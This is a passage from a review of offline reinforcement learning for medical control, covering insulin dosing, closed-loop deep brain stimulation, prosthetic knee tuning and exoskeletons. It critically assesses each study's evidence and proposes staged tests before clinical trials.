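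The gain is also small when converted to glucose. Desman and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.67 per hour, so a steady improvement of 0.13 per hour would account for the whole outside difference of 0.39. Under their reward, that hourly improvement corresponds to about 4 milligrams per decilitre for a patient between 180 and 220, or about 7 to 8 for one between 70 and 140. The discount factor also makes the policy short-sighted, since a low reading six hours later counts only 9% as much as an immediate one.

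Desman and colleagues report that patients spent the most time with glucose in range when clinicians gave doses close to the policy's. When the policy recommended more insulin than clinicians gave, average glucose was higher. But any rule that gives more insulin at higher glucose would tend to produce this pattern, much as random policies produced the U-shaped mortality curves in sepsis. The records' hourly steps may also put some glucose readings and insulin doses in the wrong order, as Frost and colleagues found in the same database.

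### What the endocrinologists' doses can show

Desman and colleagues also asked two senior endocrinologists to write hourly insulin doses for ten Boston patients and ten outside patients. They used the average of the two endocrinologists' doses as the reference. The next table shows how far other doses were from it, in units of insulin per hour.

| Source of the dose | Boston patients | Outside patients |
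| --- | --- | --- |
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Clinicians who treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior intensive care doctors, reviewing the records | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensive care doctors, reviewing the records | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners, reviewing the records | 1.23 | 2.28 |

The policy was significantly closer to the reference than the treating clinicians, and it did not differ significantly from any group of reviewers. In a further test, two other senior doctors rated the policy's and the reviewers' doses without knowing where each came from, and judged the policy's to be at least as safe, effective and acceptable.

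The results show that the policy's recommendations look reasonable to specialists, and the comparison could have exposed an obviously dangerous policy. But the dosing error measures how far a dose was from the one the endocrinologists recommended, not how the patient fared. The endocrinologists saw the whole record, including later glucose readings that neither the treating clinicians nor the policy had. This makes the policy's close agreement with them more impressive, but nobody gave the endocrinologists' doses to these patients, so it is unknown whether those doses would have worked better.

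The recorded glucose depends on the doses patients actually received. Suppose a patient received six units at ten o'clock and the endocrinologists would have given three. Their recommendation for eleven o'clock still uses the glucose that followed six units. So a full day of their recommendations doesn't describe a course of treatment that could have happened. The error measure also counts one unit too many the same as one unit too few. The significance tests compared hourly doses from only 20 patients, and doses for the same patient are correlated, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values imply.

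### From records to trials

None of these insulin studies gave a recommended dose to a patient. Desman and colleagues propose a silent test first, in which the policy runs on live data without affecting treatment, and then a clinical trial.

At least one learned insulin policy has reached a trial. Wang and colleagues published a proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning for type 2 diabetes in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, and Desman and colleagues based their clinician reviews partly on that work. Such a trial can show that a system is workable enough to study further, but larger controlled trials are needed to show that it is better than usual care. The result also wouldn't show whether a policy is safe just after heart surgery or in type 1 diabetes, since many people with type 2 still make some insulin.

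### Reading brain signals and setting the stimulation

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, causing tremor and slow movement. Deep brain stimulation treats these symptoms with electrical pulses. A generator in the chest sends the pulses through electrodes to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement. Standard treatment uses pulses of a fixed strength, which a clinician sets by trial and error. Constant strong stimulation drains the battery and can impair speech or cause involuntary movements.

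The electrodes can also record nearby brain activity. Parkinson's disease tends to strengthen activity in the *beta band*, at about 13 to 35 cycles per second, and stimulation usually reduces it. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) used this signal to adjust the pulses. Every two seconds, the generator sent its recordings to a tablet, which calculated the strength of the beta activity. The policy used the last ten values, covering 20 seconds, to choose an amplitude between zero and the clinician's usual setting. The tablet then sent that amplitude to the generator.

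If a is the amplitude as a fraction of the usual setting, the reward for each step was

- −0.3a when beta activity was below a threshold
- −1 − 0.3a when it was at or above the threshold

A policy therefore scored best by using the least stimulation that kept beta activity low. The reward did not include tremor, movement speed or the patient's opinion, because the team measured those only once, at the end of a session.

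Each patient visited the clinic about once a month. At first, the team collected data with random amplitudes above a safe minimum. Between visits, they trained policies offline on all of that patient's records and estimated how well each would do. They tested two to four policies at the next visit and added the results to the data for the next round of training.

The growing dataset made extrapolation error less of a problem. Gao and colleagues used a standard actor-critic algorithm, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The algorithm had no conservative penalty, but if it overestimated the value of an amplitude, data from the next visit could reveal the error. Meanwhile, limits on the amplitude and supervision by clinicians protected the patients.

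### What happened in the clinic

The learned policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than constant stimulation, a statistically significant reduction in all four patients. At the end of each session, the team measured how fast patients could open and close a hand and asked them to rate the treatment from 1 to 10. A smartwatch recorded tremor. On most of these measures, the learned policies did not differ significantly from constant stimulation.

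Gao and colleagues conclude that the policies were non-inferior, meaning not worse than standard treatment by any important amount. The evidence doesn't quite establish this. In a non-inferiority test, researchers set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then show that the true loss is probably smaller, whereas a lack of significant difference can mean that there were too few data. Each patient spent only 80 to 119 minutes in total on the full-sized learned policies, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. Most measures changed significantly when the team turned stimulation off, so the tests could detect a complete loss of treatment, but they might have missed a smaller loss. Short sessions also can't show how a policy would perform during sleep or over a whole day.

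The energy saving doesn't yet mean a longer-lasting device. The policy ran on the tablet, and the system lasted under four hours before the tablet or the generator fell to 10% charge. The team also trained a much smaller network to copy the policy. It saved a similar amount of stimulation energy and ran faster and more consistently, which would help if the controller moved into the implant.

### Checking the estimates against patients

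Unlike sepsis researchers, Gao and colleagues could also compare off-policy estimates with the returns measured when the policies controlled real patients' treatment in the clinic. For each patient, they built a model from past sessions and used it to simulate six policies. The model predicted the usual reward at each step and a final score based on hand speed, tremor and the patient's rating. It generally ranked the policies more accurately than importance sampling or a related method that reweights states and actions.

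*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the same group, looked at the patient's experience separately from the training reward. It also covered four patients with six policies each, and the team tested each policy for more than 100 minutes. Half of the final score came from the patient's rating, a quarter from hand speed and a quarter from tremor.

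The researchers had one score for each session of at least 300 decisions. A simple approach assigns the whole score to the last decision. Their new method spreads it over the session, so the parts add up to the full score and similar situations get similar amounts. Standard estimators can then use these step-by-step scores. The table shows how well each method ranked the six policies, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

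| Method | Patient 0 | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured training reward | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Importance sampling, score at the end | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Importance sampling, score spread out | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, score at the end | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, score spread out | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

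The first row, which may be the most important, shows that the reward used to train the policies was almost useless for predicting which ones patients would do best on. For two patients, policies with a higher reward tended to have a worse final score. A correlation that uses the size of the scores as well as their order was negative for all four patients. The sign can't be due to the reward containing only penalties while the final scores are positive, as Gao and colleagues claim, because adding a constant to every reward would make them positive without changing the correlation. With six policies per patient, the negative correlations may be due to chance, but the results don't support using beta activity and energy alone to choose a treatment.

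The estimators did better. Importance sampling with the spread-out score had an average correlation of 0.75 across the four patients, which random rankings would almost never reach. Most of the individual correlations would not be convincing alone, since a random ranking of six policies reaches at least 0.83 about 3% of the time. The test was also fairly demanding, because most of the early learned policies in the data had earned no more than 60% of the six policies' average return.

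Better rankings did not lead to better choices, however. If the team had used importance sampling to pick one policy for each patient, the chosen policy would have scored about 4% below the best available with either way of assigning the score. Several policies performed almost equally well, so a wrong choice lowered the score only slightly.

Four patients at one hospital are too few to show how often the estimates would fail in other people. More patients of the same kind still wouldn't show whether the estimators can detect a dangerous policy, which is what a hospital would most need to know before using a policy for the first time. To protect the patients, clinicians had to first reject any policy that seemed ineffective or risky, so the study tested only whether the estimators could rank acceptable ones.

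### Simulated patients or repeated visits

Insulin and brain stimulation researchers have both used simulators, but only the Duke team went on to check its predictions on patients.

| | Insulin simulator | Repeated stimulation visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What responds to the policy | Equations | The patient |
| Amount of testing | Almost unlimited | A few sessions a month |
| Dangerous policies | Researchers can test them | Clinicians must exclude them |
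| Main source of error | Effects missing from the equations | Few patients and short sessions |

Repeated visits suit brain stimulation because the signal responds within seconds and staff can restore the usual setting at once. Insulin researchers could do something similar during supervised nights in a clinic, by predicting each patient's glucose under a policy and comparing the prediction with the result. But they would learn little about rare, severe lows from a few nights. If a policy caused one on average every 200 nights, a patient who used it for ten nights would have about a 95% chance of having none. Researchers can simulate thousands of nights, but the count of severe lows is only as reliable as the simulator's equations, so supervised nights would be most useful for checking whether real patients respond to the policy's doses as the simulator predicts.

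## Do offline results hold up in prosthetic legs and arms?

Offline learning can tune a powered prosthetic knee for the person whose walking supplied the data, but there is little evidence that the resulting policy works for anyone else. Researchers can test these policies quickly because changing the knee's settings affects the next few steps. The main difficulty is that the wearer also responds to the new settings, and may walk differently than they did when the data were recorded with the old ones.

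### How a powered knee produces its torque

A powered prosthetic knee has a motor that can bend the joint, straighten it or resist its movement. Most research versions use *impedance control*, which makes the motor behave like a spring and a damper. The torque, or turning force, is

τ = K(θₑ − θ) − Cω

Here θ is the knee's current angle and ω is its angular velocity. The settings are the spring's stiffness K, the equilibrium angle θₑ at which the spring would come to rest, and the damping C, which resists movement in either direction. Suppose K is 2 newton-metres per degree, θₑ is 10 degrees and C is 0.05. If the knee is at 4 degrees and bending at 50 degrees per second, the spring contributes 12 newton-metres and the damping subtracts 2.5, so the motor applies a torque of 9.5 newton-metres towards bending.

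A prosthetic knee needs different settings at different points in a stride, because it has to support the body's weight and then swing freely. In *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2020) used a controller that divides the stride into four phases. The knee bends slightly as it takes the weight, straightens while the body passes over it, bends again as the foot leaves the ground, and straightens before the next step. Each phase has three settings, so the controller has 12 in all.

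The controller uses the knee angle and the force on the leg to detect each phase, and calculates the torque continuously. The learned policy acts less often, adjusting the 12 settings every few strides, as a prosthetist would. A bad decision therefore usually makes walking worse gradually, so someone has time to step in.

Prosthetists normally tune these settings by hand while watching the person walk. Li and colleagues say this takes hours for each person and each activity, such as level walking or climbing a ramp. Devices with more joints and activities have more settings. *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control* (Reznick, Best and Gregg, 2024) cites earlier work on a powered knee and ankle with 140 settings that took about five hours to tune.

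### Why old steps can mislead

People change how they walk when their prosthesis changes. When a prosthetic knee is realigned, for example, people with above-knee amputations alter their hip effort, trunk lean and step length. The recorded result of a setting therefore depends partly on the person's walking habits at the time.

Suppose a prosthetic knee is so stiff that it bends only 50 degrees during the swing when the target is 60, and the wearer has learned to throw the hip forward to compensate. A prosthetist lowers the stiffness. For the first few strides the wearer still throws the hip forward, and the knee overshoots to 66 degrees. After a few hundred strides the habit fades and the knee settles at 60. A learner that records only the first few strides will rate the new stiffness as too low, although it is the right one.

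The Markov assumption fails here because what happens next depends on the wearer's habits as well as the knee's error and the new settings, and the state usually omits those habits. More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because every record would end before the wearer had adapted.

Researchers sometimes change the wearer's gait deliberately. In *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, participants received visual feedback about their walking while Li and colleagues' algorithm tuned the knee. In one condition, the feedback encouraged them to spend longer standing on the prosthesis. This changed the timing of the knee's motion, so tuning the knee toward a fixed target would have worked against the longer stance. The researchers therefore lengthened the target's stance phase by 2% if the timing errors were still too large after a bout of walking.

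### Learning from 15 to 135 adjustments

Li and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the four phases. The state contains two errors, averaged over four strides. The *peak error* is the difference between the knee's most bent or straightest angle in that phase and the target angle. The *duration error* is the difference between the phase's timing and the target timing. Both targets come from able-bodied walking. The action changes each of the phase's three settings by a limited amount. For example, the equilibrium angle can change by at most half a degree per adjustment in three phases and by one degree in the other.

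Instead of a reward to maximise, the method has a cost to minimise:

cost = (peak error / 8)² + ½ (duration error / 0.24)² + 0.01 (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The peak error is in degrees, the duration error is a fraction of the stride, and a₁ to a₃ are the changes to the three settings, scaled so that the largest allowed change is 1. A peak error of 8 degrees adds 1 to the penalty, while changing all three settings by the maximum adds only 0.03. The penalty therefore does little to discourage large changes when the knee is far from its target. The discount factor is 0.9 per adjustment.

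Here Q estimates total cost instead of return, so the policy chooses the action with the lowest Q. Li and colleagues did not use a neural network for Q, because a person can walk for only 30 to 60 minutes in an experiment. They used a quadratic function:

Q(x, u) = zᵀHz

Here z is a list of five numbers, the two errors in x and the three changes in u, and H is a table of weights. Q is a weighted sum of the squares and products of these five numbers, and the method learns the 15 separate weights by policy iteration. Within the limits on each change, the best action is proportional to the errors, so a knee twice as far from its target gets twice the adjustment.

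Noise in the data can give some of the weights the wrong sign. Suppose the true effect of a stiffness change a on Q includes the term +0.2a², but the fitted function has −0.2a². The policy would then always choose the largest change allowed, because the fitted function predicts a lower cost for larger changes. The function could also predict a negative total cost, which is impossible when no single cost can be below zero. Li and colleagues prevent this by requiring H to be positive semidefinite, which means that Q is never negative, whatever the errors and changes.

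The restriction removes one kind of extrapolation error and needs little extra data, but other kinds remain. For example, if the fitted weight is 0.05 and the true weight is 0.2, Q stays positive but the policy makes changes that are too large. The restriction also does not keep the policy near the recorded adjustments, as a conservative method would, although the limit on each adjustment partly does this.

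Li, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Offline policy iteration based reinforcement learning controller*, tested an earlier version of the method on one able-bodied person, who had also provided the data. The policy, trained offline, brought the prosthetic knee close to normal motion in 10 adjustments.

The 2020 study trained policies on sets of 15, 45, 75, 105 and 135 samples, each recording one adjustment and its result. All the samples came from one able-bodied man walking with the prosthesis on an adapter. He then tested the policies on a treadmill at 0.6 metres per second, always from the same initial settings. A phase counted as a success if its peak error stayed within 1.5 degrees and its duration error within 3% for eight of ten consecutive adjustments.

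Policies trained on more data succeeded in more of the four phases, and only those trained on 135 samples succeeded in all four without further learning. The smallest set had one sample for each of the 15 weights, leaving no extra data to average out the noise. Even the largest set represents only about a quarter of an hour of walking, which is very little for reinforcement learning. The result depended on having few weights to learn, using an action that changes the knee only slightly, and testing the policies on the man who had supplied the data.

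Li and colleagues also warn against treating 135 samples as a general requirement. They changed only the number of samples, and 135 samples with less varied adjustments could produce a worse policy.

### Pre-trained policies and new users

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues let the policy continue learning while the person walked. They compared policies pre-trained on 105 of the person's own samples with randomly initialized policies. The able-bodied man did three comparisons, each from different initial settings, and a man with an above-knee amputation did one.

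| Comparison | Adjustments needed, pre-trained | Adjustments needed, random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Able-bodied man, first | 39 | 126 |
| Able-bodied man, second | 43 | 94 |
| Able-bodied man, third | 42 | 111 |
| Man with amputation | 28 | 53 |

Pre-training saved 58 adjustments on average, or about seven minutes of walking. In each comparison, the pre-trained policy needed further learning in only one of the four phases, while the random policy needed it in all of them.

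Pre-training saves time only if the data already exist. Collecting 105 samples and then making 28 to 43 adjustments takes more walking than starting at random, which took 53 to 126 adjustments. Pre-training would save a clinic time if it could use a person's records from an earlier fitting or records from other people. Using other people's records matters more, because a new wearer has none.

Li and colleagues tested three transfers, each with one person. An able-bodied man walked on level ground with a policy trained on a treadmill, and it reached its target in 46 adjustments without further learning. The man from the first experiment used his treadmill policy on a 4-degree ramp, and it reached its target in 30 adjustments. A man with an amputation used a policy trained on one of the able-bodied men. It worked unchanged in three phases of walking but failed in the first, when the knee bends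 under the body's weight.

In that phase, the borrowed policy made the error grow until it reached the safety limit of 12 degrees. The system then returned the knee to its initial settings, with which the man had already shown he could walk, and the error began to grow again. The policy needed three updates before it worked, and the process took 72 adjustments, or about nine minutes.

Li and colleagues describe their policies as robust to changes of task and user, but one partly successful transfer between users is too little evidence that they are robust to a change of user. The failure may not have been due to chance, because it occurred in the phase where the wearer's body weight and way of landing on the leg affect the knee most. A purely offline policy could not have recovered. The man could continue safely because the system monitored the error, had safe settings to return to, and kept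 learning.

### A simulator built from three minutes of walking

Newer controllers let stiffness and the other settings vary smoothly through the stride, which increases the number of values to learn. Hong, Alili and Huang (2025), in *An Offline Reinforcement Learning-Based Auto-Tuning Framework for Continuous Impedance Control*, tuned a prosthesis with such a controller from data collected beforehand. According to Le, Posh and colleagues (2026), in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*, Hong's team reduced the number of values by describing the knee's stiffness curve with two numbers instead of four and keeping damping and equilibrium angle at average values. The policy then learned from a statistical model of the results, which required testing more than 30 combinations of settings on the hardware.

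The policy varies only two numbers, so 30 trials can cover most of the possibilities and it seldom has to extrapolate. But the two numbers describe patterns found in able-bodied walking, so if a person with an amputation needs a different pattern of stiffness, the policy can't find it. Le and colleagues make this criticism in support of a rival method, but the limitation follows from the design.

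Their method keeps all the settings and uses recorded walking as part of a simulator, where the policy learns by trial and error. This is not offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the policy does not learn directly from a fixed dataset.

The device has a powered knee and a powered ankle. While the foot is on the ground, the stiffness, damping and equilibrium angle of each joint follow smooth curves, each described by four numbers, which makes 24 numbers to tune. The starting controller takes its curves from average able-bodied walking. The procedure has three steps:

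1. The participant walks on a treadmill for three minutes with the starting controller, which gives about 100 usable strides. Sensors on the prosthesis record the movement and the force from the ground.
2. The simulator replays the recorded hip movement and ground forces, and calculates how the knee and ankle would move with different settings. TD3, the online algorithm to which Fujimoto and Gu added their imitation term, searches for better curves over 5,000 to 9,000 simulated episodes. This takes 16 to 29 hours of computing, and the participant can stay at home.
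3. The participant returns on another day and tries the most promising controllers.

The reward is higher when the knee and ankle angles are closer to those of able-bodied people. It also penalises jerky torque and settings that would produce the wrong torque if the prosthetic leg moved like an able-bodied person's leg.

This design assumes that the wearer adapts little, so the simulated hip moves as it did in the recording, whatever the knee does. Le and colleagues checked this assumption by measuring how much each movement varied between controllers, as a percentage of its usual range. The thigh and foot varied by 2.7% to 6.5%, and the knee and ankle by 10.3% to 20.6%. They conclude that the assumption held for these settings and this speed.

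The contrast is weaker when measured in degrees. The thigh varied by 1.0 to 2.3 degrees, the foot by 1.0 to 2.7, and the ankle by 1.1 to 1.8. The ankle looks more variable in percentages because it moves through a smaller range. Participants also walked only seven strides with each controller, or about ten seconds. Their hips may have moved as before because they had no time to adapt.

### What happened on the real leg

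Three people with above-knee amputations each tried 25 controllers at 0.8 metres per second. Scores closer to zero are better in the table below.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of simulated and measured scores | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.997 |
| Simulated rank of the controller that did best on the leg | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Score of the starting controller | −6.17 | −5.37 | −9.50 |
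| Score of the best controller overall | −3.59 | −2.18 | −4.29 |
| Score of the controller with the best knee motion | −12.86 | −2.35 | −33.70 |
| Score of the controller with the best ankle motion | −5.12 | −4.04 | −10.04 |

The correlations are much higher than those for off-policy estimates in brain stimulation, but the test was easier. Le and colleagues deliberately took about 10 of the 25 controllers from earlier stages of training, including some that the simulator rated as poor. A simulator that could separate clearly bad controllers from good ones would get a high correlation even if it couldn't choose among the good ones, which is what a clinic needs it to do.

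For all three participants, the controller that worked best on the leg was among the simulator's top five. This is some evidence that the simulator's ranking was useful, since a random ranking of the 15 or so strong controllers would have produced that result only about 4% of the time. Le and colleagues describe these as ranks among more than 5,000 simulated candidates, but each participant tried only 25, so nobody knows whether one of the others would have done better on the leg.

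The best controllers improved the total score by 42% to 59% over the starting controller. These figures are probably a little too high, because the team picked the winner from 25 controllers using the same few strides that gave its score. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the scores stayed better than the starting controller's when each participant walked for up to 25 more episodes. The controllers in those episodes started from the winner and continued to learn, but the extra learning brought no further improvement.

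The two lowest scores come from the controllers that best matched the motion of an able-bodied knee. For participant 3, the controller with the best knee motion scored −33.70, more than three times worse than the starting controller. (The supplement gives this controller a different number from the main article, so the exact score is uncertain.) A controller can produce the right knee angles by making the joint very stiff or heavily damped, but the leg then no longer yields under the wearer as a natural one would. Le and colleagues had included torque in the reward to discourage this solution. Controllers that were best at a single joint increased the torque error by 86% to 486%.

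Even the best overall controllers did not improve the knee and ankle equally. Participant 1's controller halved the error in ankle angle but increased the error in knee angle by 5%. For participant 3, most of the improvement was at the knee, which the starting controller had let bend too far in the middle of the step.

Le and colleagues also tried learning directly on the hardware from the starting controller, without the simulator. Participant 1's score fell from −6.2 to −10.2 over 50 episodes. Participant 2's fell from −4.7 to −6.5 and partly recovered. Participant 3's fell from −11.1 to −14.5, and the team stopped at episode 35 because the participant was uncomfortable.

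They take this as evidence that tuning so many settings requires training in simulation. It shows that this form of hardware learning was a bad idea, but a better form might have worked. For safety, the team did not randomly vary the settings during hardware sessions, so each episode gave the learner data from only one controller and little evidence about what other settings would do. The learner that started from the controller that did best in simulation had both a better starting point and a memory that already held results from 25 different controllers. Li and colleagues' online learning had succeeded from random policies, with fewer settings and a much simpler value function.

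Le and colleagues' method would appeal to clinics mainly because it requires little time on the treadmill. They expect a routine fitting to need two visits with about three minutes of walking each, compared with about 20 minutes for manual tuning with Reznick and colleagues' interface. The team still had to adjust the simulated ground forces by hand for each participant. The method has been tried only at one speed on level ground, and every new speed or slope would need its own recording and simulation.

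### Offline algorithms for exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a powered frame worn around a limb to assist its movement. In *Towards Safer Rehabilitation*, Sang, Narayan and colleagues (2025) compared three offline algorithms for moving a leg exoskeleton along a set walking path: implicit Q-learning, TD3 with behaviour cloning, and ReBRAC, a later refinement of TD3 with behaviour cloning. The training data came from policies learned by PPO, an online algorithm. The offline policies followed the path more closely than the PPO policy did, and TD3 with behaviour cloning did best.

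This supports the claim that an offline learner can improve on the controller that produced its data. But the team wanted a diverse dataset, which an online learner produces as it tries good and bad actions. Records from a clinic would contain far fewer bad actions, because a therapist would stop them. The safety benefit of offline learning is also smaller if an online learner has to explore first to create the data. Patients in rehabilitation are supposed to contribute to the movement, so an exoskeleton that follows the path perfectly by doing all the work could be worse for recovery than one that follows it loosely.

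Zhong, Quinones Yumbla and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Physical Robot Device for Assisted Human Walking*, divided learning differently between offline and online stages for a soft exosuit, which assists walking without a rigid frame. They had no simulator of a person walking in the suit. Their policy first learned offline to imitate an expert's actions. As in Li and colleagues' study, the offline stage provided a reasonable starting point, and the policy then adapted online to the wearer's response.

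### Muscle signals and the prosthetic arm

A powered prosthetic hand uses electrodes on the skin to pick up electrical activity from the muscles that remain in the arm. A *decoder* uses the pattern of activity to predict which movement the wearer wants, such as closing the hand or bending a finger. To train a decoder, researchers usually ask a person to make each movement on cue and record the signals. They hold back some of the recordings to test the decoder, and the percentage of movements it predicts correctly is its *offline accuracy*.

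A model can have high offline accuracy and still control a prosthetic arm poorly. People usually make the training movements one at a time, with the arm at rest. In daily life they reach, lift and turn, which changes the signals even when the intended hand movement is the same. Sweat and small shifts of the electrodes also change the signals. The held-out recordings come from the same session as the training data, so they contain none of these changes.

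Two decoders with the same offline accuracy can perform differently in a prosthetic hand, because the timing of errors matters as much as their number. A decoder that makes 20 decisions a second with 95% accuracy makes one mistake per second on average. If the mistakes are scattered, the hand's controller can filter out any command that lasts only a twentieth of a second. If several mistakes come in a row just as the wearer lifts a cup, the hand may open.

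The wearer also reacts to the decoder. Someone who sees the hand closing too slowly will squeeze harder, which produces a signal that may not be in the training data. This reaction can make performance worse than the offline figure, or better, since people can learn to compensate for a decoder that is wrong in a consistent way. A fixed recording can't show either effect, because the person recorded was not responding to the decoder under test.

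Freitag and colleagues addressed this problem in *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment*. They first trained a decoder of finger movements on static recordings, in the usual way. People then used the decoder to play a computer game, and reinforcement learning adjusted it using the signals produced during play. Accuracy in the game roughly doubled, and performance in a separate test of finger movements improved by 39%. The separate test is more useful because a decoder could improve in the game by adapting to the game's demands. But it only measures movements made on request, so it doesn't show whether someone can carry a cup or fasten a button with a prosthetic hand.

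The method uses offline data only in the first stage. The second stage, online learning, is possible because the decoder's mistakes in a game hurt nobody. Online learning would be much less safe for a prosthetic knee, which has to hold up its wearer.

### An arm exoskeleton with untested settings

In *Investigating Adaptive Tuning of Assistive Exoskeletons using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Findik, Coco and Azadeh (2025) worked with the MyoPro 2, which also responds to muscle signals. It helps people with weak or paralysed arms to bend and straighten the elbow. It moves the elbow when the difference in effort between the biceps and triceps exceeds a threshold. A low threshold makes the device easier to start, but the device may then respond to effort that the wearer didn't intend.

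The team wanted a policy that would change the two thresholds during a movement. They collected data from two tasks, moving an empty can across a table and curling the arm. They set each threshold to values between 20 and 50 in steps of 5, and recorded ten episodes of about 40 seconds for each combination. The state consisted of the elbow motor's angle and the effort of the two muscles.

The data cover fixed thresholds well, but a policy that changes the thresholds mid-movement can lead to combinations of angle and effort that the data do not contain. Findik and colleagues recognise that the outcomes of these new settings are unknown, and that this made the learned policy hard to compare with fixed thresholds.

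The reward creates another problem. It is

r = e^(−d/c)

where d is the gap between the person's effort and the threshold, and c is a constant. The reward is highest when the two are equal. Suppose the difference in effort is 35. A threshold of 35 then earns the full reward of 1, and a threshold of 20 earns less, even though the lower threshold would let the person move with less effort. The policy can therefore raise its score by moving the threshold to whatever effort the person is already making. When Findik and colleagues looked at the recordings themselves, they judged that a biceps threshold of about 20 worked best for the curling task because it reduced the effort required. A reward based on effort and smoothness of movement would match that judgement better.

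### Is able-bodied motion the right target?

The knee studies have a similar weakness, because their rewards measure how closely the prosthesis copies an able-bodied leg. Li and colleagues acknowledge that copying one may not be what the wearer prefers, and may not give the best balance, symmetry or energy use. Their policy also matched only four points in each stride, so the motion between those points could differ from the target without affecting the reward.

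Le and colleagues defend able-bodied motion as a benchmark because it requires no sensors beyond those on the prosthesis, and because in earlier studies more normal motion of a prosthesis helped restore more normal motion in the person's other joints. That is a good reason to start with this target, but it doesn't show that a 50% better score makes walking 50% better in any way the wearer would notice. In brain stimulation, the training reward barely predicted which policies patients did best on, and neither knee study compared its reward with the wearers' own ratings.

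Other researchers have tried different targets. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Impedance Control of a Robotic Prosthesis*, made the robotic knee imitate the wearer's own intact knee. This suits the individual better than a population average, but the intact leg may be compensating for the prosthesis, so the target could change as the prosthetic knee improves. *Hierarchical optimization for control of robotic knee prostheses* describes a two-level method. One level chooses a knee motion that should make the two legs push more equally, and the other tunes the 12 settings to produce that motion.

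A third option is to ask wearers what they prefer. In *A Novel Framework to Facilitate User Preferred Tuning*, wearers used an interface to select the knee motion they liked, and reinforcement learning then found settings that produced it. Very few automatic tuning methods take the wearer's preference as their goal, according to the study.

Standard measures can miss what wearers value. In *Interactions Between Transfemoral Amputees and a Powered Knee Prosthesis During Load Carriage*, one participant gave two sets of settings similar scores for exertion but said enthusiastically that with one of them she felt like she "had an ankle". A policy rewarded for low exertion would have treated the two as nearly equal. Alili (2024), in *Wearable Robotic Solutions for Enhanced Mobility and Balance*, notes that balance and stability are among the features people with amputations want most, but designers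 seldom make them the main goal of control.

Preferences are also an imperfect reward, because they change with experience. People who use passive prostheses tend to keep the knee almost straight while they stand on it, while able-bodied people bend it as it takes their weight. Someone who has relied on a straight knee for years may dislike a bending one during the first seven strides. After a month, they may prefer it or find that it makes stairs frightening. Researchers would have to ask again after the person had lived with the leg for a while, and count stumbles and falls in the meantime.

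## What should be shown before a trial on patients?

Before a learned policy affects anyone's treatment, its developers can test it on existing patient records, on simulated patients and on a real device with nobody attached. These tests can rule out a bad policy early, but only a trial can show that a policy helps patients. The evidence gathered before the trial has to justify the risk to participants.

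### An order for the evidence

Zhao arranges the evidence as a ladder with six rungs. The first is formulation, in which researchers justify the states, actions and reward with the people affected. They then check that the records can support the comparison (identification) and carry out off-policy evaluation (estimation). The last three rungs are stress tests, prospective studies and monitoring after launch. Zhao also proposes an *evidence card*, on which researchers would state the highest rung their study had reached and describe the policies they had rejected. For most of the sepsis and insulin studies, the card would list estimation or simulation, while the brain stimulation and knee studies reached supervised use by a few people.

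The ladder comes from a single-author narrative review, which offers no evidence that following the ladder prevents harm. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives detailed advice on sensors, motors, alarms and backup modes, which Zhao barely discusses. But it gives few recommendations on machine learning and none on clinical study design, and refers developers to the agency for both. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline from an international group of experts, covers early clinical studies of AI that advises clinicians. It lists what researchers should report, such as errors and how people used the system, but it doesn't define what results would be good enough to continue.

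Suppose a team wants to test a policy that adjusts the 12 settings of a powered knee every few strides. The policy learned from 40 past fittings, and prosthetists made about 60 adjustments in each. The table shows one possible plan, with illustrative thresholds. The team should set its own thresholds before seeing any results, because afterward it could always find one that a disappointing result would pass.

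| Stage | Question | Pass | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data audit | Do the records contain the adjustments the policy would make? | 95% of its adjustments have 20 close matches, from at least 5 wearers | Records end before wearers adapt |
| Off-policy estimates | Does it seem better than prosthetists and a simple rule? | Two kinds of estimator favour it, with an effective sample size of 10 wearers | Estimators disagree, or one wearer dominates |
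| Stress tests | Where does it fail? | No failure within a stated range of weights, speeds and sensor faults | Failures too scattered to exclude |
| Simulation | Does it tune wearers who adapt to it? | Success in 95% of simulated wearers | The gain disappears in a second simulator |
| Bench test | Do the limits and fallback work on the real knee? | No breach in 10,000 strides with deliberate faults | One breach or failed fallback |
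| Silent test | Does it work on live data? | 99% of outputs on time and none outside the limits, in 20 fittings | Independent prosthetists judge an output dangerous |
| Supervised sessions | Can people walk safely with it? | At most 1 of 10 people stumbles because of it | A second such stumble, or any injury |
| Controlled trial | Are wearers better off than with usual tuning? | Better on the main outcome, without more falls | Clear harm at a planned safety review |

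If a stage fails, the team can collect better data or change the policy, but it then has to repeat the stages that the change affects.

### What the records can rule out

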